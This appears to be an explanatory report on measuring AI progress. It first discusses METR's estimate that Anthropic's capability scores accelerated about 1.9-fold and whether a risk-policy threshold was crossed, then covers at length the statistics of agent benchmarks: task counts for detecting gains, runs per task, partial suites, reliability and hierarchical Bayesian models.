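METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

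The interval contains 2, so the estimate does not establish whether progress has doubled. If the interval is read as a rough probability distribution on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The threshold would count as crossed under a rule that requires the whole interval to be below 2 to rule out a crossing, but not under a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 2 to confirm one.

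The interval also leaves out some uncertainty. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised it. According to Infobae, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes those models.

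The estimate also depends on the starting date, as does the doubling time of METR's time horizons. In Anthropic's analysis of its scores up to Claude Mythos Preview, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) with the change placed at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) with it placed at Opus 4.6. METR warns that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The policy's comparison with the fastest sustained rate partly guards against this.

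METR's overall judgement, based partly on interviews and internal data, is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, although its staff would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They attribute roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast in total, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast. According to Cotra, however, the threshold applies to overall progress, and AI need only be a plausible cause of the increase. Readers cannot fully check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

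Anthropic's estimate had already come close to this threshold. Its public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

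Cotra, who did not work on her METR colleagues' assessment, thinks that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promises a report on where the company stands against its policy. More data may narrow the interval, but as long as it contains 2, the decision depends on whether Anthropic must show that progress is below the threshold or others must show that it is above.

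## How many tasks it takes to detect a given gain

Before building a suite, an evaluator can calculate the smallest gain the suite will be able to detect. That gain depends on the number of tasks and on how much the difference between two agents varies from task to task. With 20 tasks, it is often about 20 percentage points.

### The formula for a paired comparison

Suppose two agents attempt the same n tasks. For each task, take the difference between their average scores, and let σ be the standard deviation of these differences. The average difference then has a standard error of σ/√n. As before, 80% power at the 5% level requires a true gain δ of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

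δ = 2.80 σ/√n

Solving for n gives the number of tasks:

n = 7.85 σ²/δ²

The table shows the number of tasks for three values of σ, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| σ | 20-point gain | 10-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 | 18 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 71 | 283 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 197 | 785 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed. Miller derives the same formula and calculates that detecting a 3-point gain with σ = 0.33 takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Few research suites have even 100 tasks.

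The formula assumes σ is known. When σ is estimated from a small suite, the larger t multipliers should be used, which for seven tasks are 2.45 and 0.91 instead of 1.96 and 0.84. Adding two tasks to the formula's answer has almost the same effect, so a requirement of 18 tasks becomes 20, and 71 becomes 73. The next table gives the smallest detectable gain when σ = 0.3.

| Tasks | Simple formula | With the t correction |
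|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 points | 38 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 20 points |
| 75 | 10 points | 10 points |

A suite can still detect smaller gains by luck, but it will exaggerate them. With seven tasks and σ = 0.3, a test would detect a true 10-point gain only about 12% of the time. The observed gain would usually have to be at least 28 points to be significant, which is almost three times the true gain.

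For suites of 12 tasks or fewer, Chandrahas's software includes an exact permutation test, which does not assume that scores are normally distributed. The test lists every way of reversing the signs of the task differences and counts how many give an average at least as extreme as the observed one. Like the sign test, it cannot produce a significant result with fewer than six tasks.

### Where σ comes from

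Miller's formula splits σ² into the variance of the true differences between tasks and the run-to-run variance of both agents:

σ² = ω² + (W₁ + W₂)/k

Here ω² is the variance of the true differences, W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' run-to-run variances, and k is the number of runs per task. If both agents vary as much as AIRA-greedy did on MLE-bench (B = 0.129 and W = 0.089), and their true scores correlate at 0.8 across tasks, then ω² = 2 × 0.129 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.052. With five runs per task, σ is 0.30, and detecting a 10-point gain takes about 70 tasks. With one run per task, σ is 0.48, and detecting the same gain takes about 180 tasks. Even with unlimited runs per task, it would take 41 tasks.

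The correlation between true scores matters as much as the number of runs. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.8, five runs per task would give σ = 0.41, and detecting a 10-point gain would take 130 tasks. An evaluator can estimate the correlation from earlier results.

Unpaired comparisons require many more tasks. Suppose one agent passes 50% of its tasks and another passes 60% of a separate set, with one run per task. The variances of single results are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Detecting the difference therefore takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.1² ≈ 385 tasks per agent, or 770 in all. If both agents attempted the same tasks and followed the pattern Wang found in paired comparisons, about 195 tasks would be enough.

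Grouping tasks into families further increases the number needed. With families of four and a within-family correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, which raises the requirement from 71 tasks to 178. This correlation is between the differences in the two agents' scores on each task, not between the scores themselves, so a family increases the number needed if it favors one agent but not if it is easy for both.

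Comparing many agents also reduces power. Five agents make ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten comparisons lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.5%. Detecting the same gain with 80% power then takes 1.7 times as many tasks.

Published comparisons usually fall far short of these requirements. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on agent evolution, in which a method automatically revises an agent's scaffold. The median margin was 3.4 points. With σ = 0.3, detecting a gain of that size on new tasks would take about 610 tasks.

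*The Resolution Hypothesis* also calculates how many times researchers must repeat the whole process of evolving an agent, because the same method can produce a good scaffold in one run and a poor one in the next. Adding tasks would not remove this variation. To detect a 3.4-point difference on existing benchmarks with 80% power, each method needs 5 runs on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. To detect a 1.2-point difference, each method needs 33 runs on SpreadsheetBench and 181 on Terminal-Bench.

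### Time horizons

Time horizons are best compared as ratios, so their errors are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. The following calculation is a rough approximation that METR has not published.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. On the log scale, that implies a standard error of ln(729/170) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.37. The difference between two estimates with independent errors of this size has a standard error of 0.37 × √2 = 0.53, so one measured horizon would have to be 2.8 times the other for the difference to be significant. For 80% power, the true horizons would have to differ by a factor of 4.4. At METR's November 2026 growth rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the leading horizon takes almost eight months to grow that much.

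To detect a doubling with 80% power, the standard error of the difference would have to fall from 0.53 to 0.25. If precision depends only on the number of tasks, that would take about 1,000 tasks with the same mix of lengths, 4.5 times the current 228. If the two models' errors correlate at 0.5 because both models attempt the same tasks, about 500 tasks are enough. Detecting a 20% improvement would take about 15,000 tasks if the errors are independent.

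For a strong model, the long tasks matter most. The suite would need about 140 tasks lasting eight hours or more, or 70 if errors are correlated, up from 31. For models much stronger than Opus 4.5, the new tasks would also have to be longer.

High reliability is even harder to measure. Kwa estimates for METR that measuring a 99% horizon takes about 300 diverse tasks in each length band. That number is enough only if the agent passes every task.

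But an agent that is reliable enough to pass this test will often fail it. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass all 300 tasks only 22% of the time, and passing 80% of the time would require a true rate of about 99.93%. Allowing one failure raises the number of tasks needed to 473. Small suites can establish only much lower reliability. With 95% confidence, 29 successes in a row show a rate above 90%, and seven show a rate above 65%.

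### More tasks or more runs per task

Extra runs reduce only part of the error, but they may be so much cheaper than new tasks that they are still worth buying. Suppose each task costs C to build and calibrate, and each run costs R. A suite of n tasks with k runs each costs n(C + kR), and the variance of its mean score is (B + W/k)/n. For a fixed budget, the variance is therefore proportional to

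(B + W/k)(C + kR) = BC + WR + BRk + WC/k

Only the last two terms depend on k. One grows with k and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of runs per task is therefore

k = √(CW/(RB))

In *TasteVal*, building a task and paying for three human attempts costs roughly $30,000, and a run costs about $300. With the variances from AIRA-greedy, the best number of runs per task is √(100 × 0.69) ≈ 8. The table shows what a budget of $650,000 would buy.

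| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10.2 points |
| 3 | 21 | 8.7 points |
| 8 | 20 | 8.4 points |
| 20 | 18 | 8.6 points |
| 50 | 14 | 9.7 points |

Any number of runs from 3 to 20 gives nearly the same precision, so an evaluator does not need to know the variances exactly. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* uses six runs, well within this range.

For a paired comparison, ω² replaces B in the formula. With ω² = 0.052, the best number of runs rises to about 13.

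Reusing tasks has the opposite effect. If ten agents will attempt each task, each agent's share of the building cost is a tenth as large, and the best number of runs falls from 8 to about 3. With a hundred agents, it falls to one. A developer who plans to test every new model on the same suite should therefore spend more on building tasks and less on repeated runs. This assumes the tasks stay useful. If agents soon pass most of them, or the solutions leak into training data, fewer agents will share the cost.

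An evaluator using someone else's suite doesn't have to build tasks. If the budget doesn't cover the whole suite, one run on each of many tasks is better than several runs on a few. After running every task once, the evaluator can only spend any remaining budget on repeat runs.

### Running only part of a suite

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested how much of an existing benchmark an evaluator needs to run to learn which of two agents would win on the full benchmark. Huang took published results for agents that had attempted nearly every task, revealed the task results in random orders, and checked what an evaluator could have concluded after each additional 5% of the tasks.

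The decision rule bootstrapped the paired differences seen so far. It gave a result only if at most 5% of the resamples showed the opposite result and the tasks covered every group, such as every code repository, roughly in proportion to its size. Otherwise the comparison stayed unresolved. Huang counted a fraction as sufficient if no more than 5% of decisions in either direction were wrong, no more than 5% came before the tasks covered every group, and no more than 25% of comparisons remained unresolved.

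The table shows the smallest fraction needed to tell whether one agent leads at all, leads by more than 5 points, or leads by more than 10 points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Over 5 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
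| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 300 | 276 | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

After a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the rule met its targets for errors and coverage but left 94% of the comparisons unresolved. Huang links this high unresolved share to variation between tasks and repositories.

AppWorld needs 15% of its tasks and SWE-bench Verified needs 90%, and the coverage rule may be the reason. Huang grouped AppWorld's tasks by test split and difficulty, whereas SWE-bench Verified has 12 repositories, some with so few tasks that a partial run can easily miss one. Close scores probably do not explain the difference, because about 70% of pairs differ by more than 10 points on both benchmarks.

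Close scores matter more on SWE-bench Lite, where about 28% of pairs differ by 5 points or less. Considering only leads of more than 10 points reduces the fraction of tasks that is enough to detect them to 35%. Relaxing the coverage rule by one task per repository also reduces the fraction, to 75% for detecting any lead.

Part of the difficulty comes from the bootstrap, which treats the observed tasks as a sample from an infinite population. Once 95% of a benchmark has been run, only 5% of the results are unknown, so the standard error for predicting the full result is √0.05, or 22%, of the bootstrap's estimate. A rule that used this fact could resolve more of the close comparisons. Huang tried one such rule, but it used a worst-case bound and was even more cautious.

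Choosing the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but they never covered all the domains and led to several wrong conclusions.

These fractions do not apply to small research suites. AppWorld's 15% is 88 tasks, more than most research suites contain, while 15% of a 20-task suite is three. Huang also states that the study predicts the result on the completed benchmark, not performance on future tasks. Even running all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite would leave some error in an estimate of performance on future tasks.

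### When more tasks stop helping

A result may also depend on conditions that don't change when tasks are added to the suite. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much several such conditions contribute to scores on 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability, the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things being ranked. A reliability of 1 means there is no measurement error.

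Rankings of complete agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks in the main analysis. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84, because models that do well in one scaffold may do badly in another. Even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

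Evaluators comparing models should test them in several scaffolds. Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also help. Hardy and colleagues estimate that drawing the same number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running all the tasks.

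The limit on what adding tasks can achieve is uncertain, because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. A benchmark with high reliability can also rank a wide range of agents well but fail to detect a small gain from one model to its successor. If agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a reliability of 0.94 leaves an error of about 5 points in each score. Two agents would then need to differ by about 20 points for a test to have 80% power.

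### Continuous scores

Grading tasks as pass or fail discards information, since a narrow failure counts the same as a severe one. If scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is the average score, detecting a small improvement from passes and failures takes 1.57 times as many tasks as detecting it from the scores. With a pass mark one standard deviation above the average, it takes 2.3 times as many.

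This advantage depends on a point of improvement meaning roughly the same thing on every task, and on extreme scores being rare. On MLRC-Bench, the differences between Gemini and Claude have a standard deviation (σ) of 41 points, mostly because of Claude's score on machine unlearning. At that σ, detecting a 10-point gain would take 133 tasks. Without the unlearning task, σ would be 18 points and detecting the same gain would take 25 tasks. Setting a minimum score in advance would reduce the effect of extreme low scores, but it would also hide how badly an agent can fail.

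*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates failed runs from the scores of successful ones. Across three tasks, 21% of runs failed to clear a basic hurdle. Differences between agent setups accounted for 39% of the variance across all runs and 46% among the runs that cleared the hurdle, so scores were somewhat more repeatable in the successful runs. But the paper warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the variance estimate. Ignoring failures would also favour an agent that rarely succeeds but scores well when it does, so evaluators who use this split need to report both the failure rate and the scores of successful runs.

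### Tasks near an agent's limit

As with time horizons, tasks that an agent passes about half the time give the most information about a small change in its ability. A task with a 95% success rate gives only 19% as much. A suite with 20 tasks at 50% and 80 tasks at 95% is therefore about as informative as 35 tasks at 50%. Dropping the easy tasks would save most of the cost of running the suite and lose less than half the information.

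The calculation assumes that all agents find roughly the same tasks hard. If a new agent fails some tasks that other agents find easy, a suite without those tasks won't reveal the weakness. The suite's average score also measures performance on tasks at one level of difficulty rather than on research tasks in general.

Evaluators must also avoid scoring an agent on the same runs they used to choose the tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator keeps the 50 or so that it failed. Its recorded score on those tasks is zero, while an equally good agent would score about 50%. Rerunning the first agent removes this bias if its chance of passing is the same on every task. Otherwise, the selected tasks will still tend to be unusually hard for it, which gives any other agent an advantage.

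A suite well matched to today's agents will become too easy as agents improve, so comparisons over several years need tasks with a wide range of difficulty. Kwa writes that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in one or two years, and acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a hierarchical model with several levels, such as answers within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within domains. The model pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has few results. This method, called partial pooling, assumes that the groups are similar enough for results from one to help estimate the others.

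Luettgau and colleagues say that their framework gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where t-tests become unreliable. According to *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, the framework also handled agent tasks that models always or never solved. But a stable estimate can still be far from the truth if the prior is wrong.

One of their examples shows how strongly a prior can affect estimates from small samples. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1,257 coding answers with its 6,768 reasoning answers. Their prior implies that the standard deviation between domains is probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 points near a success rate of 50%. The thousands of answers easily outweighed this prior, giving estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. With only ten answers per domain, the prior would outweigh the data. Even if the standard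 deviation were fixed at 0.2, observed rates of 50% and 80% would give estimates only about 3 points apart.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating priors openly and checking what results they imply before fitting the statistical model. They also propose calling two models different if their 95% intervals do not overlap and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. For two independent estimates of equal precision, detecting a given gain by requiring non-overlapping intervals takes about 1.7 times as many tasks as testing the difference directly.

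Treating two agents as equivalent when one's interval lies inside the other's is unsafe for small suites. With a uniform prior, an agent that passes 4 of 7 tasks has a 95% credible interval from about 25% to 84%. This contains the interval for an agent that passes 70 of 100 tasks, which runs from about 60% to 78%. The two would count as equivalent, although the first could have a true success rate of 30%. Smaller suites produce wider intervals, so this condition is easier to meet.

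*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also waits for intervals to separate, adding runs until they are narrow enough. This can save runs on a fixed set of questions, but it cannot replace new questions. Adding levels to a hierarchical model does not necessarily help. When *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applied HiBayES to agent tests, a model with tasks grouped by benchmark fitted slightly better than one that also grouped benchmarks by domain.

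An evaluator can express the information in a prior as an equivalent number of tasks. With σ = 0.3, a prior on the average gain with a standard deviation of 10 points (0.1) carries as much information as 0.3²/0.1² = 9 tasks, so it would outweigh the results from a seven-task suite.
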